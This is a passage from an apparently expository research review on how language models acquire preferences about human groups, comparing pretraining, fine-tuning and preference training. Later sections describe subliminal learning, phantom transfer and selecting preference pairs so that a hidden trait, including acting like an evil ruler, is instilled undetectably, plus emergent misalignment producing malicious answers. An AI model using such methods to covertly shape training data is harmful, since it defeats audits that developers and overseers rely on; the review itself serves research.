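If the leaning does come from text, models from different companies should share it, since they all learn from much the same web. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of 21 models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI over 500 varied outcomes, and found that models agreed more the better they did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The spread in utilities between models with similar scores fell almost in a straight line as scores rose, with a correlation of −97.6%. Each data point pools five models, and neighbouring points share most of them, which makes the trend look smoother than it is. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesise that overlapping pretraining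 data is the cause.

Part of the convergence may only be a fall in noise. Weaker models answer less consistently, and inconsistent answers hide agreement. Psychologists have a standard formula for this:

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two models' utilities, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities, the share of the variation in each model's measured utilities that isn't noise. If the true correlation is 0.8, the measured correlation is 0.24 when both reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.76 when both are 0.95. The models would appear to converge as reliability rose, even though their underlying preferences hadn't changed. Agreement over 500 outcomes is also weak evidence of agreement about groups, because any competent model will rank some outcomes the same way, such as a kayak above an asteroid strike.

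In the October 2025 rerun, American and Chinese models mostly ranked races similarly, but not countries. These results provide a better test, since a good explanation has to account for both.

Overlap in the training texts explains the results for race fairly easily. The American values that *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found in Chinese models weakened only slightly when the researchers asked in Chinese or told the models to answer as Chinese people. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that base models, given suitable prompts, already converge on the answers typical of finished assistants, and that fine-tuning on deliberately implausible metaphors failed to teach them new ones. But every model also learns about Nigeria and France from the same web text. Overlap could be the full explanation only if that text's associations with countries were weaker or more mixed than its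 associations with race, and nobody has measured whether they are.

Similar guidelines could explain both results. Racism is a standard concern in safety training, unlike choices between Nigerians and Italians, so developers might push their models the same way on race and leave countries to chance. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives this some indirect support. It asked 105 models for one-word answers to questions with many acceptable answers, and heavily post-trained assistants gave the common answer most often ("oak" made up 95% of the answers to one question). But guidelines ask for equal treatment, so training would have to overshoot, and in the same direction at several companies. Kimi K2 also fits this explanation poorly. Arctotherium says that it often behaves unlike other models because of its different optimiser and post-training, yet it also put white people last.

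Shared preference datasets are a less plausible explanation than shared guidelines. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, but the leading companies have their own data. The public datasets also conflict, since LMArena users vote against the refusals that Anthropic's annotators reward.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that models trained on another model's outputs pick up its preferences. DeepSeek V3.1 may have learned from OpenAI's models in this way, since it closely matched GPT-5 on race and both treated countries almost equally. But the two ranked immigrants and native-born Americans in opposite orders, so if DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's models, it didn't copy all of their preferences.

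Models that are better at reading the question would agree where one answer is clearly right. That skill may explain why several of the larger models treated countries almost equally. It can't explain the results on race, where the developers' own principles call for equality but the models agreed on an unequal ranking.

The variation in country rankings may not come from differences between companies. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano come from the same developer and presumably share much of their training data. But on the same question about deaths, only GPT-5 treated countries almost equally, and the two smaller models differed sharply on the Chinese. Rankings that vary this much within one model family probably depend on chance variation in training or on measurement noise. All three models put white people last, so that ranking probably has a stronger cause, which could be in either the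 text or the post-training.

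## Training experiments that separate the base model from the preference data

Correlations can't show whether a leaning came from the pretraining text or from post-training, but experiments can vary one and hold the other fixed. If two base models still differ after training on the same preference data, that data can't explain the difference. When copies of one model differ after training on different preference data, the cause must be the data or chance. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, but mostly on political opinions or values such as freedom, and seldom on how models treat human groups.

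### Reward models that favour "freedom" or "love"

One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3. In the token search for "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma model favoured "love" and the Llama model favoured "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two families differ in general.

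Ten open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored nouns as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for the best thing ever, in various wordings, and half for the worst. The nouns came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency words are about a person's own goals ("success", "freedom", "skills"), and communion words are about relationships ("love", "family", "friends").

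On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, so they can't come only from how acceptable the words are to mention, which would affect both kinds of question alike. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same direction on both kinds of question, so acceptability could explain those results.

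The families differ only in degree. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, and the Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, averaging 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma. Size may also have contributed to the difference, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

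### The same difference before preference training

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues ranked 82 of the nouns by the probability that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned them, instead of by reward. Llama again ranked nouns about agency higher, while Gemma ranked nouns about communion higher, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. The base versions of the two models showed the same split, so preference data can't have created it.

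That doesn't prove that the pretraining text did. Google and Meta used different text, vocabularies and training procedures, and the researchers compared only one pair of base models.

They then used the mathematics of RLHF in reverse, to find out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The rearrangement behind DPO gives the answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

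Here $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. In practice, this formula gives extreme scores to junk. If Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the ratio is a thousand, yet neither model will ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

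where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the answer and $q$ is Llama's. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 20% of the time and Llama 60% (invented figures), the score would be 0.4 × ln 3, or 0.44. The code fragment would score practically zero. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score picked out all ten.

"Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for the question about the greatest thing, at 0.50. "Love" was second from the bottom at −0.39, just above the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. However, these comparisons all used instruction-tuned versions.

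### Identical preference data, different starting models

In the decisive experiment, researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings. Both starting models were instruction-tuned, so anything the reward models inherited could have come partly from Meta's and Google's post-training.

In one pair of runs, a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model each went twice through about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset. Christian and colleagues saved each model every 1,000 steps and ranked the agency and communion words. The gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, then stayed roughly constant. Both models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and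 "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

The gap may have stopped shrinking because training had run out of new comparisons. Each step used 16 comparisons, so by step 4,000 training had used about 64,000 of the 77,000, and most of the remaining steps repeated old ones. Runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback, support this explanation. The gap was smaller in runs with more comparisons, and about 100,000 largely removed it.

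But the same amount of data did not narrow the gap between Llama and a third starting model, Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama remained after 106,000 comparisons in the Skywork run.

Two reward models from other developers, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences. These results show that a large dataset doesn't guarantee convergence, but they don't establish how much data ordinary training would need.

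Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models are not a blank slate, and their experiments support that. But in those experiments, 100,000 comparisons nearly removed one difference that pretraining had left. Each prompt and answer together had at most 1,024 tokens, so the comparisons contained no more than about 200 million tokens. Llama 3's pretraining text was more than 70,000 times as long.

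Chance may also have affected these results, because the researchers appear to have trained only one reward model for each combination of starting model and data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) shows how much repeated runs can differ. Its researchers fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the examples. The model's hindsight bias scores were 0.00, 0.35 and 0.38. The split between "freedom" and "love" is probably not due to chance, since it appears in so many models, but the exact amount of data needed to remove it might be.

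The reward models from these matched runs are public, but no one seems to have tested them with rescue questions. If the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions ranked nationalities differently, the difference couldn't come from the preference data, which they share.

### Honesty and kindness in assistants

Assistants show a similar influence of the starting model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models weigh honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and the model must choose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

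$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

$U$ is the overall utility of an utterance. $U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well the listener could work out the true rating from it, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ measures how good the listener would feel about the rating it suggests. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The three weights, each written $\omega$, show how much priority the model gives to each of these.

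Murthy and colleagues trained two starting models, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with every combination of two preference datasets and two methods. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless and UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset focused on honesty and following instructions. The methods were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF.

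As expected, training on UltraFeedback increased the weight the models put on information, and training on Helpful and Harmless increased the weight they put on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama whichever dataset was used, and the two models didn't converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. The researchers cautiously conclude that the starting model may matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

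The design favours that conclusion because all the PPO runs used the same ready-made reward model, so changing the dataset in those runs changed only the prompts and the example answers. On one measure, the balance the speaker wants to appear to have, the four PPO runs ended up at about the same value, while Qwen and Llama stayed apart under DPO. Evidently, a shared reward model can sometimes override a difference between starting models. Because Alibaba and Meta had already trained both models as assistants, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the companies' own post-training.

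Some values may form during pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in several families and found that the base models already had patterns of internal activity that match people's moral labels. Post-training strengthened or weakened these patterns, depending on the family. A model could represent moral ideas in this way without acting on them, so these patterns are weak evidence of how it makes choices.

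### How example answers change a model's opinions

The reward-model experiments leave out supervised fine-tuning, a stage that Bhatia and colleagues followed closely. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and fine-tuned each on one of two public sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains short tasks and answers written by a language model.

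At regular intervals, the researchers asked the model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" It answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged the results. They call the change in such an average over a stage of training its drift:

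$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start})$$

where $v_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$. For example, if a model goes from neutral answers 30% of the time to 68%, the drift for neutrality is 0.38.

The smaller Llama model's answers about immigration became more neutral when it was trained on WildChat, and nearly all of the shift took place in the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. These results match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, often because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a side, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and the shifts in opinion were unintended.

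Some of the early change may come from the base model learning to answer questions, not from a shift in its opinions. But that can't explain why the two datasets produced different stances from the same starting model.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation using UltraFeedback and Helpful and Harmless, and report that it caused "minimal to no value drift". Their figures are less clear-cut. With UltraFeedback, one method raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. The change on immigration was larger than the one caused by fine-tuning on Alpaca. Most of the other changes were smaller. It seems that example answers set most stances and ordinary preference data adjusted them.

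### Preference data with a larger value gap

The small effect of preference data could be a property of the methods or of the data. To find out, Bhatia and colleagues measured the value gap in each comparison, as the distance between the stances of the preferred answer and the rejected one:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p(s\mid y_w)-p(s\mid y_l)\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over support, neutral and oppose. The gap is zero if the two answers take the same stance, and about 1.41 if one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. In both public datasets, most gaps were close to zero. The paired answers usually differed in tone, length or style rather than stance.

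The researchers then created data with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a Qwen model write one answer in favour and one against. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer as preferred. They trained models with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no frozen copy of the starting model and therefore no KL penalty. SimPO scores an answer by its average log probability per token and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a fixed margin.

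The table shows how far each method raised the stance it was rewarding, for questions about immigration.

| Model and earlier example answers | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
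| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

With fewer than a thousand comparisons per topic, DPO changed opinions as much as supervised fine-tuning had. It was less effective when the preference data opposed the model's existing stance, most clearly for Qwen. PPO hardly changed the opinions of the models trained on WildChat, but it shifted the model trained on Alpaca strongly against immigration. The Alpaca results may be unreliable, because the paper reports exactly the same changes for a Qwen model as for Llama, presumably by mistake.

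Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to its KL penalty, and SimPO's to updates that shrink once the model favors the preferred answer by the required margin. The KL explanation is doubtful. PPO's penalty had a weight of 0.05 and DPO's beta was 0.1, which nominally let PPO change the model more, although the scale of the reward scores also matters. SimPO has no such penalty and still changed the model's values little. A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the parameters. Following common practice, the researchers set it 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The experiment shows that preference data with a clear value gap can change a model's values, but it doesn't establish which method is inherently strongest.

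Two of the topics relate more directly to human groups. With WildChat's Llama model, DPO on answers against gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights raised opposition to them by 0.61. On racism, the results moved in the opposite direction from the training. Rewarding answers labelled as supporting racism lowered measured support by 0.07, and rewarding opposition raised measured support by 0.18. GPT-4o may have counted some answers that took racism seriously as support for the topic. The researchers didn't test whose lives the models would save.

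### What each stage can undo

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* measured how hard it is to remove a preference learned in an earlier training stage. It used American survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. The researchers fine-tuned 11 copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of these answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They then trained each copy again on every mixture.

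In a second round of supervised fine-tuning, each copy became even-handed when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic, regardless of what it had learned before. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the copies little, and the most one-sided copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become even-handed.

The formulas for the two methods predict this difference. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, regardless of where it starts. Preference optimisation multiplies the model's existing odds by a factor that depends on the data, and balanced data gives a factor of one, which leaves the odds unchanged. If a model favours one side by 99 to 1 and beta is 0.1, about 61% of the comparisons must favour the other side for the exact solution to reach even odds.

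The same study found that trained models usually exaggerated the imbalance in their data. Letting them reason before answering brought them closer to the proportions in the data, much as Mazeika reported that reasoning brings exchange rates closer to 1. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on survey questions that the training data didn't cover. Opinions in example answers could therefore affect questions nobody wrote examples for. But the study measured only opinions, not how models value different groups.

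In at least one case, preference training mattered more than supervised fine-tuning. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. Most base models gave heads and tails nearly equal probability, as a neutral predictor would, but many instruction-tuned models gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the harmless task.

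The Allen Institute for AI releases a copy of its OLMo models after each stage of training, so Nguyen could see when this preference appeared. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared at the DPO stage. In OLMo 3 32B Think, a related model trained for reasoning, it didn't appear at any stage. The Instruct model's preference data compared ways for an assistant to respond, while the Think model's data compared strong and weak reasoning. So the effect probably depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ, as the value gap would suggest, and not on DPO itself.

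The findings of the two main studies may be compatible, although at first they seem to disagree about whether values come from pretraining or from supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly left pretraining aside and compared sets of example answers, showing that these can quickly change a stance they express. Christian and colleagues showed that a preference between words can last through a company's whole post-training, since the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma had the same split as their base versions. Ordinary example answers contain plenty of opinions on politics but probably few comparisons between freedom and love, so a preference from pretraining may survive until later data address it.

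If that is right, a ranking of nationalities in rescue questions may well be inherited from the base model, because few example answers or comparisons would bear on it. Post-training is more likely to change how a model treats racial groups, since safety training usually covers racism. Both predictions extrapolate from small open models and from values other than group rankings. Bhatia and colleagues cite some support for the role of example answers in a larger model, a 2026 blog post in which Engels and colleagues attribute the safety properties of Google's Gemini to supervised fine-tuning.

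### Group preferences before and after post-training

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of exchange rates between a base model and the assistant made from it, but no published study seems to report one. If a base model doesn't answer a question with a letter, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B". With OLMo, they could measure the rates after every training stage. They would also have to report the fitted slopes, because a base model may respond only weakly to the number of lives.

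The nearest substitute is a hiring study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, each from a different developer. The researchers gave the model a job vacancy and two applicants and had it choose which one to call for an interview. They varied one applicant's name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation date to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations and collected 121,600 decisions from each version of each model.

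Arcuschin and colleagues had proposed a similar test, which would compare a base model with its post-trained counterpart. They suggested that safety training might overcorrect, so that models trained to avoid harming disadvantaged groups end up favouring them, but said they had no direct evidence.

The comparison gives this idea little support on race. Post-training raised the callback rate for Black applicants relative to white ones by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, and two models accounted for nearly all of that increase. The table shows the largest changes that Bone and colleagues report, in percentage points.

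| Model | Difference in callbacks | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Black minus white | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Granite 4 | Black minus white | −6.5 | +1.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | Women minus men | +3.3 | +9.8 |
| Granite 4 | Older minus younger | 0.0 | −10.0 |

In Gemma 3 and Granite 4, post-training removed a preference for white applicants and left the models nearly neutral. Without those two models, the average shift on race was close to zero. The models generally leaned towards Black applicants, so in most cases the base model must already have had that lean. On sex, post-training shifted the models towards women by an average of 1.1 points, or 0.5 without Nemotron. This shift is small but statistically significant, and it is in the direction expected from overcorrection.

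These results suggest that the race and sex preferences in this test come mainly from pretraining. They don't show whether the same is true of the large commercial assistants, whose post-training is more extensive. Base models also choose more erratically, which can hide a preference. The applicants' qualifications explained 9% of the variation in the base models' choices, compared with 17% after post-training.

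Post-training made the models more alike. The average correlation between two models' demographic biases rose by 0.09, and their agreement on which applicants to choose, regardless of group, rose by much more. Post-training could therefore partly explain why assistants from different companies resemble one another, even where each model's bias began before post-training.

Age was the exception. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues used the intermediate versions of OLMo to trace the change to supervised fine-tuning, which also improved the model's choice of qualified applicants more than any other stage. The two effects may be connected. If two versions of an applicant list the same jobs but one graduated twenty years earlier, a model that reads more carefully might infer that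 the older one's career had stalled. The shift may then reflect an inference about careers rather than a lower value placed on older people. Either way, it is the clearest case so far of post-training making many models treat a group less favorably, although no developer is known to have intended this.

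## Experiments that instil a preference, openly or through unrelated data

The hiring study by Bone and colleagues traced a bias against older applicants to one stage of training, but not to any particular feature of the training data. Researchers can learn more about how data produces a preference by choosing one, training a model on data they control, and checking whether the preference appears. In some experiments the data expresses the preference openly, as in Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic answers for and against immigration, while in others the data never mentions it. These experiments show what training can do, but they don't show what happened to GPT-4o or any other commercial model.

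### Training on the votes of simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people picked by lot to settle a public question. They simulated every member with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using profiles drawn from US census data, such as age, occupation, income and state, plus an added party affiliation. Ten simulated members considered each pair of outcomes. Two of them, chosen at random, each contributed one to three sentences of discussion, and then all ten voted on which outcome was more valuable.

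The votes became the target for fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If $p$ is the share of citizens who voted for option A, the loss for that question is

$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the model's probabilities for the two letters. The loss is smallest when $P(A)$ equals $p$, so a vote of seven to three trains the model to pick A 70% of the time. A second term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been, to preserve its other abilities.

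Training raised the share of the model's answers that matched the assembly's majority from 41.7% to 79.6%, measured on 3,187 questions held back for testing. The first figure is odd, since random answers would match about half the time. A revised version of the paper replaces the discussion with six citizens voting alone, and reports a rise from 73.2% to 90.6%. That starting point is more plausible, because Meta trained both the model that voted and the model that learned from the votes.

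The test was also fairly easy. The original experiment built all its questions from 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 training questions on average, and a test question usually paired two outcomes from training. High accuracy shows that the model learned an order for those outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes absent from training.

As a broader check, the researchers compared models' preferences over US policies with those of politicians, whom Llama 3.3 70B also simulated. On a chart of these preferences, the trained model's political bias was visibly smaller. The study's general outcomes included some policies, such as a national carbon tax, so these policy questions may not have been entirely new to the model either.

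It is unknown whether the training changed how the model values any group. A diagram in the paper presents equal value for American and Norwegian lives as a goal of such training, but the results cover only agreement with the assembly and political position, not exchange rates. A change is plausible, since Phan, Kim and colleagues' political training changed exchange rates without including any questions about lives. It need not have been towards equality, because all the simulated citizens were American, and real Americans might well value their compatriots' lives more.

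Each vote is Llama 3.3 70B's prediction of what an American with a certain job, income and home state would choose, not a real person's choice. If Llama ranks nationalities, its ranking can enter the votes and then the smaller model. The researchers' choices also affect the votes. In the revised version, they made half the citizens Democrats and half Republicans, whatever their state, and told Llama not to assume far-left views for the Democrats or moderate views for the Republicans. Both choices push the assembly to the right, perhaps to offset a leaning in Llama.

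### A preference passed on through numbers

Anyone who read the assembly's votes could see the preference they would teach, but a preference can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply in the wrong format, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When prompted for its favourite animal, the student outputs "cat" more often than before.

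The effect can be very strong or almost absent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. When training adjusted all of a student's parameters, the student named the cat 3% of the time. Another student was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. With the smallest possible set, that student named the cat 87% of the time.

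Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer with full fine-tuning once they used 500,000 sequences, so *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) now looks too strong in concluding from similar comparisons that LoRA causes the effect. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

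Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. One proposed explanation is that concepts and unrelated tokens become entangled inside a model, so that anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A model with different parameters would presumably have different entanglements. However, Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer between different models, so a shared starting model clearly helps but isn't strictly necessary.

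Preferences about countries and religions can spread more widely when the teacher writes ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan answers everyday requests, and researchers remove every answer in which a filter or another model detects the preference. Students from other model families can still pick it up. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports similar results for leaders, places and religions, but notes that the effect isn't strictly subliminal because the text keeps faint associations with its target. Training on data from a teacher that favoured Stalin sometimes produced a model that favoured Lenin instead. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models can often identify the preference in phantom-transfer data by reading it.

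The effect seen with numbers can't explain how human annotators' attitudes would reach GPT-4o, because annotators share no starting model with it. It is also unlikely to pass a group valuation from one company's model to another's. If DeepSeek's model learned a racial ranking from OpenAI's outputs, those outputs probably contained at least faint traces of the ranking. The effect is most likely within one company, when a model learns from the outputs or judgements of a closely related model.

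These studies have measured models' favourites, not how they value different groups of people. A model that names Britain as its favourite country would not necessarily choose to save British people first.

### Preference pairs with a hidden combined effect

The teachers in those experiments followed an instruction when they wrote the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, instead started with existing preference data that nobody had written to convey a hidden trait. Training models on selected pairs from this data made them favour a particular animal, answer in another language, or act like an evil ruler.

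The principle is that small effects add up. Let $s$ be an instruction such as "You really love owls". An answer $r$ to prompt $p$ leans towards owls, in this sense, if the instruction makes the model more likely to write it. Aden-Ali and colleagues propose that the size of this lean is roughly the product of two lists of numbers:

$$\log P(r\mid p,s)-\log P(r\mid p)\;\approx\;\langle v_s,\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

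Here $v_s$ describes the direction in which the instruction moves the model, and $\psi(p,r)$ describes the example. The angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Almost any example has a small positive or negative lean towards almost any instruction, even if a reader would see no connection. The effect of a preference pair depends on the preferred answer's lean minus the rejected answer's. If these differences are positive on average, training moves the model as though someone had given it the instruction.

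An example with invented numbers shows why the preference is hard to notice in the data. Suppose that each pair pushes the model towards owls by 0.02 on average, with random variation between pairs that has a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 pairs, the expected total is 2, which is hidden by chance variation of about 10. Over a million pairs, the expected total is 20,000 and the variation is only about 1,000. An auditor who reads a hundred pairs therefore has almost no chance of detecting the preference that the full dataset will instil.

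Syla and Li's lecture notes on this work, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), explain that the researchers first removed examples directly related to the target and, for the language experiments, used only English examples. The effects sometimes carried over to a student model from a different family than the model used to select the examples, which is expected if models represent examples in similar ways. Syla and Li also suggest that the training mostly brings out latent tendencies in the model. If so, a hidden signal could more easily strengthen a ranking that began in pretraining than create a new one.

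Selection is essential here because pairs that lean in opposite directions may largely cancel out in an unselected dataset. But a judge that consistently prefers one kind of answer is also selecting, whether or not anyone intends a particular result.

A stronger KL penalty can increase the effect. When Feng and colleagues trained students on selected pairs with DPO, raising beta from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the hidden preference, and at 0.02 the students in one dataset barely acquired it. This is compatible with the earlier formula, in which a smaller beta enlarges a leaning, because that formula describes the model's answers to the training prompts, whereas the preference for owls shows up on other prompts. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained student can't memorise thousands of separate pairs, so it fits them with one simple change that affects everything it writes.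 A developer who raised beta to protect the model from annotators' slight majorities could therefore strengthen a hidden preference.

### A general character from narrow examples

Training data can also have wide effects when its content is easy to see. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

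*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative test, in which most of the broad effect disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course. A model that had only learned to write bad code should have behaved the same way in both cases. One explanation is that the model learns from the examples what sort of author would produce them. A malicious programmer would probably be malicious about other things too, whereas a security teacher wouldn't.

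Studies of models' internal activity support this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns that correspond to undesirable characters. One of these patterns largely controls the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The characters therefore seem to come from pretraining, and fine-tuning makes one more prominent. This explanation may be incomplete, since *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the models also become worse at keeping any one character consistent.

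Milder data can have a similar effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier experiments in which training on outdated bird names made a model write as if it lived in the 19th century, and training on another narrow dataset gave a model a pro-Israel slant.

A ranking of human groups could arise this way. If annotators reward answers that sound like a compassionate aid worker, training might bring out that whole character, including a habit of putting the poorest countries first, even though no annotator compared two nationalities. This would fit GPT-4o's order of countries, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture. Ordinary preference data also gives much weaker evidence about its author than a dataset full of sabotaged code does.

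### Feedback from AI judges

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's verdicts can carry a preference when the model judges text but writes none of it. Developers who replace annotators with a language model often treat its verdicts as information about quality only. In the experiment, a neutral student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as judge. The sequence that this instruction made relatively most likely was labelled preferred, and the one it made relatively least likely was labelled rejected.

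DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.47 on the study's scale, compared with a student whose judge had no bias. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the preference fell by 7.87. This reversal is good evidence that the labels caused the change, because both students trained on the same sequences. The results were weakest for pandas, and the researchers write that clear consistency across animals "remains a challenge".

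The set-up also gave the judge more influence than the researchers suggest. They describe each label as a single bit of information, but there are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst sequence from five, which amounts to about 4.3 bits. The choice also rested on a calculation that isolated the effect of the bias. A commercial judge usually reads two answers and states which one better meets given quality criteria, so its choices should convey much less of an unrelated preference. The researchers ran only preliminary tests of judges that give written verdicts.

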